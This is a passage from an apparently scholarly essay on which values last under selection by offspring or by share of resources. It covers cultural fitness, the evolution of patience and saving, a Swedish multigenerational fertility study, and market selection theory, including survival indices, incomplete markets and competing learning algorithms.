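The correction can be much larger for values that people learn, because a teacher and a pupil may share a value without being related.

### Adopters or offspring?

Researchers who study cultural evolution disagree about how to measure the success, or "cultural fitness", of a custom or belief. The philosophers Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend the simple rule of counting each adopter once.

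The main opponents of Ramsey and De Block, including the psychologist Susan Blackmore and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, count copies, so a melody succeeds whenever anyone copies or stores it. Ramsey and De Block object that this confuses growth with reproduction. Botanists studying whether white foxgloves are replacing purple ones count plants rather than flowers, because one large plant may carry many flowers. Similarly, suppose a designer backs up a T-shirt drawing on several devices, a factory prints thousands of the shirts and sells 5 per cent of them, and a small group of buyers take twenty each. Ramsey and De Block measure the design's success by how many people took it up. Unsold shirts and backup files matter only if they lead more people to do so.

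By this measure, a custom can succeed by helping its holders have more children, by being easy to pass on, which Ramsey and De Block call transmissibility, or by being hard to give up, which they call stickiness. Celibacy reduces the number of children people have, yet many people have adopted it. The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd define natural selection on culture more narrowly, as change that results from the effects of holding a custom, and treat people's preference for imitating some customs over others as a separate force. On either account, a custom that lowers fertility can last if it attracts enough recruits.

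Another objection is that success in culture may have no consistent ranking. A joke that is hard to learn but unforgettable might coexist with either of two weaker jokes, even though one of the weaker jokes would displace the other if only those two competed. Ramsey and De Block reply that biology has similar cases. Male side-blotched lizards come in three colours, and each colour outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third. A fitness value therefore applies only to a particular set of competitors. This reply shows that the concept is coherent, but not that anyone can use it to make forecasts. *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), an essay sceptical of Darwinian social science, notes that calculations of cultural fitness are still not common in sociology and history journals, about forty years after the idea appeared.

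A value can take over a population even if its selection coefficient, counted in offspring alone, is always negative. In an invented example, people who hold a persuasive value raise 0.8 children each, and other people raise 1.1, where 1 would keep numbers steady. Children start out with their parents' value. Each holder also converts 0.5 outsiders per generation while outsiders are plentiful, and fewer as they become scarce. At first, the number of holders grows by 30 per cent a generation and the number of outsiders by about 10 per cent. The holders' share of the population keeps rising after that, because each conversion adds a holder and removes an outsider. Eventually nearly everyone holds the value, nobody is left to convert, and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation.

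Hanson's argument applies again if some families resist conversion and pass their resistance on. If they make up one person in a thousand when everyone else has converted, and they keep growing by 10 per cent a generation while the rest shrink by 20 per cent, they will be half the population after about 22 generations, or 650 years. A value that lowers fertility can therefore spread for a long time before it declines. It will decline only if parents can pass on resistance faster than persuaders find ways around it.

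### Saving under Malthusian limits

Economists have also modelled which attitudes to work, saving and the future would last if success meant leaving more descendants. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), Hansson and Stuart assume that population grows until the environment can support no more people. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness under those constraints, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

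The people who remain in this model follow the "golden rule" of saving, which means they save at the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption that all of them can enjoy. A family line that saved nothing would leave the next generation no tools or barns, and one that saved everything would have nothing to eat. In a textbook economy where output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, the golden-rule rate is a third of income. People in the model act as if they added up the wellbeing per head of all generations, present and future, without giving later ones less weight.

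Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that this implies the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future benefits, should equal the long-run growth rate of the population. Hansson and Stuart use the growth of European populations since 1500 to estimate it at between zero and a few per cent a year. They also argue that harsh environments select for people who like to work and save, and suggest that this may be why regions with cold winters were the first to escape Malthusian poverty. That suggestion is much more speculative than the golden rule. Collins points out that it fits poorly with the Malthusian picture, in which greater productivity leads to denser population rather than more capital per head.

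Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, identifies two further assumptions in the model. The first is that consumption translates into surviving children, so a family line that consumes more also reproduces more. The second is that savings are safe from thieves and pass to the saver's children. Where raiders take whatever people store, saving does not help a family line leave more descendants. People in Western countries save much less than the golden rule would require. This counts against the model as a description of people now, but the model could still describe what competition would lead to if subsistence conditions returned.

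### Why sexual reproduction makes people impatient

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Rogers (1994) reaches a higher discount rate by taking account of sex. Rogers assumes that genes influence patience, that selection has already reached a point where no mutation affecting patience could spread, and that birth and death rates at each age stay constant.

Consider a mother who can use some resources now or save them for her daughter, who will receive them at the age the mother is now. Let T be the number of years between them, i the interest rate and g the growth rate of the population. The daughter receives e^(iT) for each unit saved. Because she will then be the age that her mother is now, a unit does as much for her chance of having further children as it would do for her mother's today. But she has only a 1/2 chance of carrying the mother's gene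 for saving, and population growth makes each later birth a smaller share of the total, by a factor of e^(−gT). The gene neither spreads nor declines if

e^(iT) × 1/2 × e^(−gT) = 1, which gives i = (ln 2)/T + g.

For most of human history, g was close to zero. With T at 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, i is 2.4 per cent a year, which Rogers considers reasonably close to real long-term interest rates.

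The model also predicts that patience varies with age. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculates that a woman of 20 should value a better chance of survival at age 40 about half as much (53 per cent) as the same improvement now, because most of her childbearing will be over by then. For delays of more than fifty years, the model predicts a discount of about 2 per cent a year at every age.

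Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, undermine the close match with interest rates. They point out that a mother of 20 can save for her newborn daughter to use when the daughter is 20, and a mother of 30 can save for hers to use at 30. By Rogers's formula, the first needs an interest rate of 3.5 per cent and the second 2.3. A market with one interest rate cannot satisfy both, so for most such gifts the best amount to save is nothing, and the formula no longer determines the rate. Rogers also treats all daughters as having equal evolutionary value, although a daughter with an inheritance has better prospects than a sister without one. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, this mistake leads to too little saving. They accept Rogers's basic insight that one can derive what people should care about from reproductive prospects.

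The general lesson about inheritance does not depend on the figure of 2.4 per cent. Selection favours providing less for the next generation when parents pass on only half of a trait's genetic basis than when they pass on all of it. In a message titled *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) therefore expected greater patience to win once people could pass on information by means other than sex. Discounting at 2.4 per cent a year reduces the weight of a benefit a century away to 9 per cent of what it would be without discounting.

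### Swedish families in two currencies

In Hansson and Stuart's model, consuming more means having more descendants. One Swedish study has followed families for long enough to test whether prosperity and descendants still go together in a rich country. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They recorded the social position of each person's parents and how many children the parents had, and used national registers to trace all the person's descendants born by the end of 2009.

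Counting descendants at a single date is misleading because some are still having children. The researchers therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing family, and weighted the result by relatedness to the ancestor. The total is the ancestor's estimated long-term fitness. The table shows differences measured in standard deviations, adjusted for birthweight, mother's age and other circumstances of birth.

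| Outcome for a person born 1915–29 | Parents had 7 or more children, compared with 1 or 2 | Parents were unskilled manual workers, compared with higher non-manual |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Entering university | −0.96 | −1.41 |
| Family income | −0.21 | −0.77 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | +0.12 | −0.10 |

People from large families did worse at school and earned less, but had slightly more descendants. The figure of +0.12 is for each child, and the parents of seven had at least three and a half times as many children as the parents of two. Parents who limited their families had fewer descendants, and their children's success did not make up for this later. Among the people born in 1915–29, too, those with more children had more descendants across the whole range of family sizes.

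Having few children left people with fewer descendants, but high social position did not. The children of manual workers had slightly lower long-term fitness than the children of parents with the highest social position.

The social advantage of small families also shrank with each generation. Parents' family size explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among their children, 1.1 per cent among their grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among their great-grandchildren. The advantage was largest for families that were already well placed, which may help explain why prosperous parents keep their families small.

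By 2009, people from manual workers' families had more great-grandchildren than people from the best-placed families, which appears to contradict the last row of the table. This was because the poorer lineages had children a year or two earlier in each generation, so more of their great-grandchildren had been born by the cut-off date. Shorter generations would be an advantage in a growing population, but Goodman and colleagues note that they may only hasten extinction where each generation is smaller than the last. If every person leaves 0.8 successors, a lineage with 25-year generations falls to 26 per cent of its original size after 150 years, while one with 30-year generations falls to 33 per cent.

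The study supports the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children, and that they still strive for them where nearly all children survive anyway. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* gives some support to the historical part of this explanation. It reports that richer people in small-scale societies, especially men, often have more children, although the pattern is far from universal. The Swedish data cover only one region and include no genetic information. They also record what parents did rather than what they valued, so they cannot show that a wish for large families is becoming more common.

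### If parents do not die

The number of offspring determines which values last only if children tend to keep their parents' values. If couples in one group raise four children each and other couples raise two, but half the group's children leave, the group stays the same size and the children who leave add to the rest of the population.

The argument also assumes that children replace their parents. It is weaker if principals do not age, though it can be partly repaired. The psychologist Liane Gabora, a critic of cultural fitness, argues that fitness makes no sense without clear generations. Ramsey and De Block answer that one can measure a value's share of the population at two dates, which works just as well for people who live for a thousand years. How firmly principals hold their values then matters more than how they raise their children. A long life alone does not preserve a value,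 since a principal with a 1 per cent chance of abandoning it each year has an even chance of still holding it after 69 years.

The predictions about patience would change more. In Rogers's model, the factor of one half disappears when savers benefit from their own savings, because they share all their genes with themselves. Robson and Robalino derive a discount rate equal to population growth plus the death rate. If nobody dies and the population is constant, both terms are zero, and selection no longer favours impatience.

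The largest change is that a principal who never dies leaves no inheritance. Other people's children get the principal's land, savings or machines only if they buy them, win them or vote to redistribute them. While there is room to grow, a childless principal still becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the population, as Hanson predicts. Once there is no more room, births have to stop until somebody dies, and each value's share of the population stays the same unless people change their minds. A childless principal could then live indefinitely alongside one with a hundred children, and might own more.

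## Which values last if success means a share of resources?

A principal who never dies competes through wealth rather than heirs, and economists have a detailed theory of who keeps wealth in the long run. It began as an argument about firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to know which course is most profitable. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that a firm whose behaviour happens to maximise its returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, while other firms lose resources. Other economists applied the same reasoning to investors, arguing that those who forecast better grow richer and so invest more and more money based on their forecasts.

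The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this claim the market selection hypothesis. Their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) surveys the models that test it. In the main models, nobody has children, dies or persuades anyone else, so people who hold a value can gain or lose resources only through how much they save and how well they invest compared with other people.

### A betting pool

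In the simplest model, either A or B happens each year, and the chance of A never changes. Traders can buy two assets, one that pays out only if A happens and one that pays out only if B does. They value consumption by its logarithm, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much to them as going from 20 to 40. Each trader has a discount factor, β, the weight they give a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. If β = 0.97, next year's benefit counts for 97 per cent as much.

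Such a trader does best by consuming a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year and investing the rest in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who gives A a 60 per cent chance puts 60 per cent of the investment on A, whatever the price.

The market then works like a betting pool with no bookmaker. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally patient and invest 100 each. Ann believes A has a 60 per cent chance, so she puts 60 on A and 40 on B. Ben believes the chance is 50 per cent and splits his money evenly. The pool holds 200, of which 110 is on A, so a claim that pays 1 if A happens costs 110/200 = 0.55. This price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A happens, Ann collects 60/110 of the pool, about 109, and Ben gets about 91. If B happens, Ann collects 40/90 of the pool, about 89, and Ben gets about 111.

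The same arithmetic describes how a careful observer would learn the chance of A. Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses, 60 per cent and 50 per cent, and at first thinks them equally likely. After the observer sees A once, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 54.5 per cent, which is also Ann's share of the pool after A. Blume and Easley show that, for any number of traders and years, wealth moves between traders just as probability moves between hypotheses. If one trader's belief is correct, that trader ends up with all the wealth.

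Suppose the true chance is 50 per cent. In a typical pair of years, A happens once and B once, and Ann's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Her mistake costs her 4 per cent every two years. Over many years, this loss becomes almost certain to outweigh any good luck she has.

### The survival index

If traders also differ in patience, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied each year by the ratio of their discount factors, because the more patient trader reinvests more. Let ρ be the true chance of A and ρᵢ the chance that trader i gives it. The average yearly change in the logarithm of the wealth ratio between traders i and j is then sᵢ − sⱼ, where

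sᵢ = ln βᵢ − I(ρᵢ) and I(ρᵢ) = ρ ln(ρ/ρᵢ) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρᵢ)].

The number sᵢ is the trader's survival index, and I(ρᵢ) is the relative entropy of the trader's belief, a measure of error that is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. In this example, the difference between two traders' survival indices is the selection coefficient between them, counted in wealth.

Blume and Easley's central theorem covers a much wider class of markets than the betting pool. If total resources stay within fixed limits and people can trade claims on every possible outcome, any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption tends to zero with probability one.

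The table gives the index for four traders when the true chance of A is 0.5.

| Discount factor | Believed chance of A | ln β | Cost of error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.5 | −0.0305 | 0 | **−0.0305** |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |
| 0.96 | 0.5 | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| 0.98 | 0.7 | −0.0202 | 0.0872 | −0.1074 |

If all four trade together, the accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.97 eventually holds almost all the wealth. The ratio of its wealth to that of an equally accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96 grows by about 1.04% a year, so it doubles in about 67 years and goes from 50:50 to 99:1 in about 440.

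If only the traders in the second and third rows were in the market, the one who is wrong about A would outlast the one who is right, because greater patience would make up for the error. Prices would then settle at levels that reflect the mistaken belief. However, the advantage is only 0.0002 a year, while luck moves the logarithm of their wealth ratio up or down by about 0.2 each year. It would take more than 900,000 years for the accumulated advantage to equal the typical accumulated effect of luck. On any shorter timescale, the difference between these two traders is effectively neutral.

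Luck matters less when errors are larger, but it can still outweigh them for a lifetime. After 100 years of betting against Ben, Ann still has about a 14 per cent chance of being the richer of the two. This kind of luck plays no part when traders differ only in patience. They have the same beliefs and make the same bets, so the more patient one gains on the other every year.

The theorem allows several survivors if they tie for the highest index. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5, and two equally patient traders put it at 0.4 and 0.6. Neither has an advantage, and their relative wealth wanders at random. Blume and Easley show that each will own almost everything at some times and almost nothing at others. So even with a selection coefficient of zero, shares don't stay steady, and a neutral value could lose nearly all its resources by chance.

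### Why tastes drop out

The survival index includes a trader's patience and beliefs, but not the payoff function, which describes how much the trader gains from each level of consumption. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give a short proof that the payoff function can be left out.

When people can trade claims on every outcome, each buys consumption until its expected benefit, discounted for delay, is in proportion to its price. Write u′(c) for the value of one more unit to someone consuming c, and pᵢ(h) for the probability that trader i gives to a history h, the list of everything that has happened up to year t. Since all traders face the same prices,

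uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ) = K · (βⱼ/βᵢ)^t · pⱼ(h)/pᵢ(h),

where K is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. The right-hand side depends on patience and beliefs. If trader j has the higher survival index, it grows without limit as the years pass. The left-hand side must grow too, so either uᵢ′(cᵢ) rises without limit or uⱼ′(cⱼ) falls to zero. The second is impossible, because trader j cannot consume more than the whole economy provides, and even at that level another unit is worth something. So one more unit must become ever more valuable to trader i, which happens only if trader i's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

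The proof puts only mild conditions on the payoff function. More consumption must always be better, each further unit must add less than the one before, and the value of a further unit must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Within those conditions, what people want from consumption does not affect their survival, so someone who spends on opera has the same prospects as someone who spends on gardens if they are equally patient and equally accurate.

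The payoff function can still affect how fast the loser declines. With logarithmic payoffs, the value of one more unit falls by about 1 per cent when consumption rises by 1 per cent. If it falls by about 3 per cent for both traders instead, the equation above implies that the ratio of consumption between equally accurate traders with discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96 doubles in about 200 years rather than 67.

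One kind of taste is not neutral. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, point out that a person with wrong beliefs is indistinguishable from a person with correct beliefs who cares more about some outcomes than others. Suppose a patriot knows that good and bad years for the country are equally likely, but cares 1.5 times as much about everything that comes after a good year as about everything that comes after a bad one. With logarithmic payoffs, the patriot puts 60 per cent on good years, as Ann did, and loses 0.0204 a year to an accurate rival.

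A person who merely wants to spend more in certain years does not have this problem. Someone who gives away 1.5 times as much in a famine year buys extra claims that pay out in famine years and gives away the proceeds. This does not change the wealth they carry forward, so the habit has no cumulative cost.

Scruples about investing can be expensive too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of war each year, and an investor who dislikes profiting from war puts only 5 per cent of the portfolio in assets that pay off in wartime. This costs the investor 0.021 a year, about as much as Ann's mistake. An investor who held none of these assets would be ruined in the first year of war.

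### Patience is the trait that lasts

Patience and accuracy both raise the index, but accuracy is hardly a value. A person can hire a better forecaster or copy a successful portfolio without changing what they want. But a person who becomes more patient does change what they want, because they give the distant future more weight when deciding how much to save. If good forecasts became available to everyone, the market would select mainly on differences in patience.

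When success means a share of resources, selection for patience also has no natural stopping point, whereas in Rogers's model of offspring it settled at a discount rate of about 2.4 per cent a year. If one trader discounts the future at 2.4 per cent a year and another at 0.5 per cent, the second trader's wealth doubles relative to the first's every 36 years, and a third who discounts at 0.1 per cent would displace them both.

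In the extreme case, someone who always saves and never spends may end up richer than everyone else, but the fortune does nothing for any value that requires spending. In a 1992 model with fixed rules for saving and investing, Blume and Easley found that the trader who saved the largest fraction and bet according to the true probabilities eventually controlled all the wealth, whether or not the trader had any reason to act that way. In 1999, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner similarly found that a firm that maximises the discounted sum of dividends it pays its owners will almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms could be ones that had not maximised profits.

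### Can the reckless survive as a group?

An earlier section described a gamble that multiplies a person's holdings by 2 or by 0.4, and showed that the average holding grows while the typical one shrinks. In 1991, Bradford DeLong and three other economists made a similar argument about rash investors, whom they called noise traders because such investors act on worthless information. They argued that each noise trader is likely to do badly, but a few will be so lucky that the group's share of wealth rises.

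Blume and Easley reject this with a model in which each trader bets on a separate coin. With infinitely many traders, the reckless group wins because its result depends on the average outcome of the bets. With any fixed number of traders, each reckless trader's share eventually shrinks to nothing, and so does the group's.

In the gamble, the average can soon become a poor guide to what a group will hold. Over 30 rounds, the average holding depends mostly on people who win about 25 times, and only about one gambler in 6,000 wins that often. A group of a thousand will probably have nobody so lucky, so its total will fall below what the average implies. A larger group keeps up for longer, but even a million gamblers would fall behind within about 60 rounds.

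Recklessness can last among animals that take risks independently of one another. It could also last among investors if lucky ones kept dividing their winnings among many people or funds whose bets succeed or fail independently, but dividing the winnings would itself be a way of reducing risk.

### Growing economies

The theorem requires total resources to stay within fixed limits. If the economy grows forever, the payoff function comes back into the index. Let γ measure how quickly a person's appetite for more consumption fades. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more unit falls by about γ per cent. For people whose γ stays constant, and an economy that grows at the rate g, Blume and Easley find that the index becomes, in this notation,

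sᵢ = ln βᵢ − I(ρᵢ) − (γᵢ − 1)g.

Economists usually call γ relative risk aversion, but Blume and Easley note that the result has little to do with risk, since it would also hold if the future were certain. A person with a high γ who expects to be richer later has little reason to save, because extra consumption will be worth little to them then. When the economy grows at 2 per cent a year, having a γ of 2 instead of 1 is a disadvantage of 0.02 a year, about the same as believing a probability is 0.6 when it is 0.5.

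Growth therefore favours people who keep wanting more. A collector who would enjoy a thousandth painting nearly as much as the first has a lower γ than someone who would be content with a house and a garden. If the two were equally patient and accurate, the collector's share of resources would grow relative to the other person's. If resources shrank instead, the more easily satisfied person would have the advantage. Selection thus depends on how soon people have enough, though still not on what they buy.

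In a growing economy, a trader's share of wealth can also tend to zero while their standard of living keeps rising. One example is the pair of accurate traders with logarithmic payoffs and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the less patient trader's wealth still grows by about 1 per cent a year, even when the other owns nearly everything.

Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If their preferences are the same, those with wrong beliefs eventually vanish, but Yan's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow". Kogan and colleagues describe a constant error about growth whose yearly penalty is half the square of the ratio of the error to the economy's volatility. In an invented case where yearly growth typically varies by 3 percentage points and an investor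 overestimates it by half a point, the penalty is 0.014 a year. With logarithmic payoffs, the investor's wealth relative to an accurate rival's would halve in about 50 years, and the investor's share of their combined wealth would take about 660 years to fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

Yan also finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate. In the invented case, a discount factor about 0.014 higher would cancel the error. People surely differ by this much in patience, so wealth is poor evidence that its owner's beliefs are correct.

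### When appetites fade fast enough

Kogan and colleagues examine how far the original theorem extends to two traders with the same payoff function but different beliefs. They prove that the less accurate trader vanishes if total resources stay within fixed limits or if γ never exceeds some ceiling. Otherwise the outcome depends on which of two opposing changes is faster. The traders' beliefs grow further apart as evidence accumulates, which pushes their consumption apart, but γ may rise as the traders grow richer, which pulls their consumption closer together.

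In one example from Kogan and colleagues, each additional unit of consumption above a certain level reduces the value of the next by the same proportion. The gap in consumption between the two traders then grows by a steady amount each year, while the economy grows exponentially. With the numbers used for one of their diagrams, the gap widens by 0.125 units a year along a typical path. If total resources start at 1, after 500 years they reach about 11,800 and the gap is about 62. The mistaken trader then has 49.7 per cent of the total, and this share approaches a half over time.

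The usual assumption that γ is constant lies exactly on the border. In another of their examples, where resources grow steadily, the mistaken trader survives if γ rises as any constant power of wealth, however small the power. Selection on resources is therefore weakest among people whose appetites fade quickly as they get richer, since they have little reason to take the last part of anyone else's share. Survival is also distinct from the power to move prices. The published version, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2017), *Market selection*, develops this distinction, and the next section discusses it.

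These models tie dislike of risk to willingness to postpone consumption. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička 2011) lets the two vary separately while giving both traders the same preferences. An accurate and an inaccurate trader can then both survive for a wide range of plausible parameter values. An optimist may even take over if people dislike risk enough, because risky assets then pay high returns and the optimist holds more of them. If people are also willing to postpone consumption, an optimist who expects high returns saves more to take advantage of them. A mistaken belief can therefore help a trader survive by making them save more or take more of the risks that pay well.

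Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, therefore describes survival in terms of "effective" discount factors and beliefs, which summarise how traders actually spread consumption across time and outcomes. This fits Blume and Easley's remark that preferences affect selection only through the behaviour they lead to.

### Missing markets

Accurate traders take wealth from inaccurate ones by betting against them, which they can do only if the market offers the relevant bets. Economists call markets complete if people can trade claims on every possible outcome, and incomplete otherwise. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the market selection hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets, where payoff functions can affect survival.

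The 2008 survey describes a case where two traders can buy only one asset, which doubles an investment each period. One trader, the realist, knows this, while the other, the optimist, is certain that it triples the investment. Both have payoff functions that lead them to save more when they expect higher returns, so the realist saves a quarter of their wealth and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the true return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the realist's. After ten periods the realist, who began with half of their joint wealth, has less than 2 per cent of it. If the two could have bet on the asset's return, the realist could have profited from the optimist's error.

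Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that such failures occur beyond special examples. When there are fewer independent assets than possible outcomes, many different beliefs lead a trader to make the same trades. Suppose people can bet on whether it rains, but not on whether a day without rain brings sun or snow. Someone who badly misjudges how often those days bring snow rather than sun never loses a bet because of it. Coury and Sciubba prove that any trader who survives in such an economy could hold some wrong beliefs and survive in the same way. They also construct economies where a trader survives despite being both mistaken and less patient than an accurate rival.

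Real markets are very incomplete: people cannot sell claims on most of their future earnings, or on whether their grandchildren will be religious. As a result, many differences in outlook have no effect on wealth, and others affect it through saving in ways that can reward mistakes. This weakens the case that competition for resources selects strongly for accuracy, though it does not show that patience stops mattering in general.

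### Death and changes of mind

The theorem also applies only if traders live long enough for small advantages to compound. Over a 50-year working life, the wealth of the accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.97 would grow by only 68 per cent relative to that of the one at 0.96. If heirs' values were unrelated to their parents', the lead would pass to an heir with random values and the process would start again.

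In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) model traders who occasionally die and are replaced by newcomers with random initial beliefs. They bet on a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a well-known journalist writes an optimistic article, and the true chance of "yes" is the average belief of all living traders. The traders learn by giving more weight to recent events. Although the markets are complete, disagreement never ends and the market does not favour traders with accurate beliefs.

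The price in this model is the average belief weighted by wealth, which differs from the true chance, the unweighted average. Some people happen to hold beliefs that let them profit from the difference, and those who bet boldly and win become very rich. Although everyone receives the same income, inequality becomes about as great as in real economies. Lucky people hold much of the wealth at any time, so chance partly determines whose values have wealth behind them. The result depends on special features of the model, above all that people's beliefs determine the true chance, but it shows that complete markets are not enough for selection to work.

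People can also change their minds within their lifetimes. Blume and Easley deliberately leave imitation out of their models. They defend this choice for financial markets, where people may trade much faster than they learn from each other, but expect the opposite in slow markets such as housing in a small town. Attitudes to saving may resemble the slow case. If the wealth ratio between two groups takes 67 years to double, a generation persuaded by an argument for thrift or generosity could reverse the change before it has gone far.

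### Competition between learning methods

The traders in the betting pool never revised their beliefs about the chance of A. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares investors who learn by different methods. This matters in practice because algorithms now do much of the trading on stock exchanges. In the model, investors bet on a repeated random event in complete markets and reinvest everything, so they don't differ in patience.

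A Bayesian investor starts with a list of hypotheses about the probabilities and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. A no-regret learner makes no assumptions about what generates the events. It adjusts its investments so that it does not fall far behind the best fixed way of dividing its money, chosen in hindsight. Regret is this shortfall, measured in the logarithm of wealth. A learner counts as having no regret if the shortfall per round tends to zero, even if the total keeps growing.

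Easley and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals the difference in their regret, apart from a constant for their starting wealth. An investor therefore survives only if its regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's. A Bayesian whose list is finite and includes the true probabilities has expected regret that never exceeds a fixed amount. The regret of the best no-regret methods can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. This is excellent by the usual standards of computer science, but an investor whose regret keeps growing like this will vanish when competing against such a Bayesian. If the difference in regret is ½ ln T, the learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls as 1/√T, to a hundredth after 10,000 rounds and a thousandth after a million.

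A Bayesian that leaves the truth off its list of hypotheses does much worse. Its beliefs settle on the closest hypothesis available, and it loses in every round because of the remaining error, so any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. If the error in its probabilities is ε, the loss is at least 2ε² a round. Against a competitor with constant regret, it can expect to hold half the market for a time at most proportional to 1/ε², so a Bayesian with one tenth of the error can last a hundred times as long. A Bayesian that has the truth on its list but randomly gives slightly too much or too little weight to new evidence also fails, even if these errors average out to zero, because its beliefs never settle.

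Easley and colleagues propose two compromises. One keeps a little weight on every hypothesis so the investor can recover when conditions change. The other uses the Bayesian method but switches permanently to a no-regret method if its results fall too far behind.

The time these processes take depends on the number of bets rather than the number of years. An error of 0.01 costs at least 0.0002 a round, which is negligible for someone who makes one large decision a year. An algorithm with that error that stakes all its wealth a thousand times a day would lose half of it relative to an accurate rival in less than four days. Faster trading does not speed up selection for patience in this way, because the effect of a discount factor depends on how much people spend per year. In markets run by algorithms, differences in forecasting skill could disappear long before differences in patience have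 much effect.

### Values outside the model

These models represent patience as a number, but a person's patience often depends on what they care about. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today has to spend while those people are alive. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible in a million years can keep investing. The first person will tend to act like a trader with a low discount factor and lose share to the second, although their aims would count equally in the index if both could wait. A later section considers settings where people with urgent aims could postpone their spending without giving up those aims.

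The model also leaves out work and leisure, because traders receive fixed incomes. In a real economy, people who love leisure earn less and have less to invest, unless their income comes from capital, an exception that matters more under the full automation discussed later. Parenthood is missing too. In the model's terms, the cost of bringing up children would count as consumption, and dividing an inheritance among four children would not change the total held by people with the family's values if all four kept those values. A gift would likewise count as the donor's consumption if the recipient spent it, but saving it would move resources from people with the donor's values to people with the recipient's.

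Some people care about relative position and would rather have half of a small economy than a tenth of a large one. The payoff functions above depend only on a person's own consumption, so they cannot represent this preference, or the wish that nobody else should be poor. Property is also perfectly safe in these models. No trader can steal from another, tax a fortune or forbid a kind of investment, and a majority with little wealth cannot vote to redistribute the holdings of a patient minority.

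## Does influence follow wealth?

Voters can decide how much of a fortune its owner keeps, even if none of them owns much. So people can have influence while losing the competition for resources, or without ever entering it. How closely influence follows wealth depends on what a person is trying to change. Prices respond mainly to money, group decisions to votes, and beliefs to persuasion and example.

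### Moving prices without wealth

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006) shows that a trader with almost no wealth can still move prices a great deal. This contradicts a further implication of Milton Friedman's argument for market selection, that traders' mistaken beliefs should stop affecting prices once those traders lose their money.

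The simplest example is an economy that lasts for one period. Its only stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, and everyone lives on that dividend. The chance of a dividend below x is x², so low dividends are rare. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, and people can buy claims that pay out only if the dividend takes a particular value. Prices are in units of a safe bond that always pays 1. The average dividend is 2/3, but the stock costs only 0.5 because it pays little when people value extra consumption most.

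A newcomer then arrives and picks a small number δ. If the dividend is below δ, the newcomer wants all of it except a fraction δ. Otherwise, the newcomer wants a fixed amount, δ(1 − δ). With δ at 0.01, the newcomer takes 99 per cent of the dividend when it is below 0.01, which has a probability of one in 10,000, and 0.0099 units otherwise. This requires about 3 per cent of all wealth, and the price of the stock falls to 0.248. With δ at 0.001, the newcomer needs only 0.3 per cent of all wealth, and the price is 0.249. As δ shrinks towards zero, so does the newcomer's wealth, but the price tends to 0.25, half its level before the newcomer arrived.

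The newcomer can do this cheaply because there is so little to buy. When the dividend is below 0.01, other people are already very poor, and the newcomer leaves them with a hundredth of what they would have had. With logarithmic payoffs, this makes another unit a hundred times as valuable to them. The bond pays in full in these cases, so their share of its value rises from 1 per cent before the newcomer arrives to nearly half afterwards. The stock pays almost nothing in these cases, so its price in bonds falls by half.

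Kogan and colleagues also study a longer-lived economy where two traders start with equal wealth and consume only at a final date. One of them, the pessimist, always underestimates growth. In one of their cases, the final date is 400 years away. Suppose that growth typically varies by 15 percentage points a year and the pessimist's estimate is 4.5 points too low. Their formulas imply that after 133 years the pessimist will typically hold about 0.25 per cent of all wealth, yet the stock will sell for about 1/400 of the price it would have without the pessimist. The effect is so large because the traders will disagree for another 267 years and consume nothing until the end.

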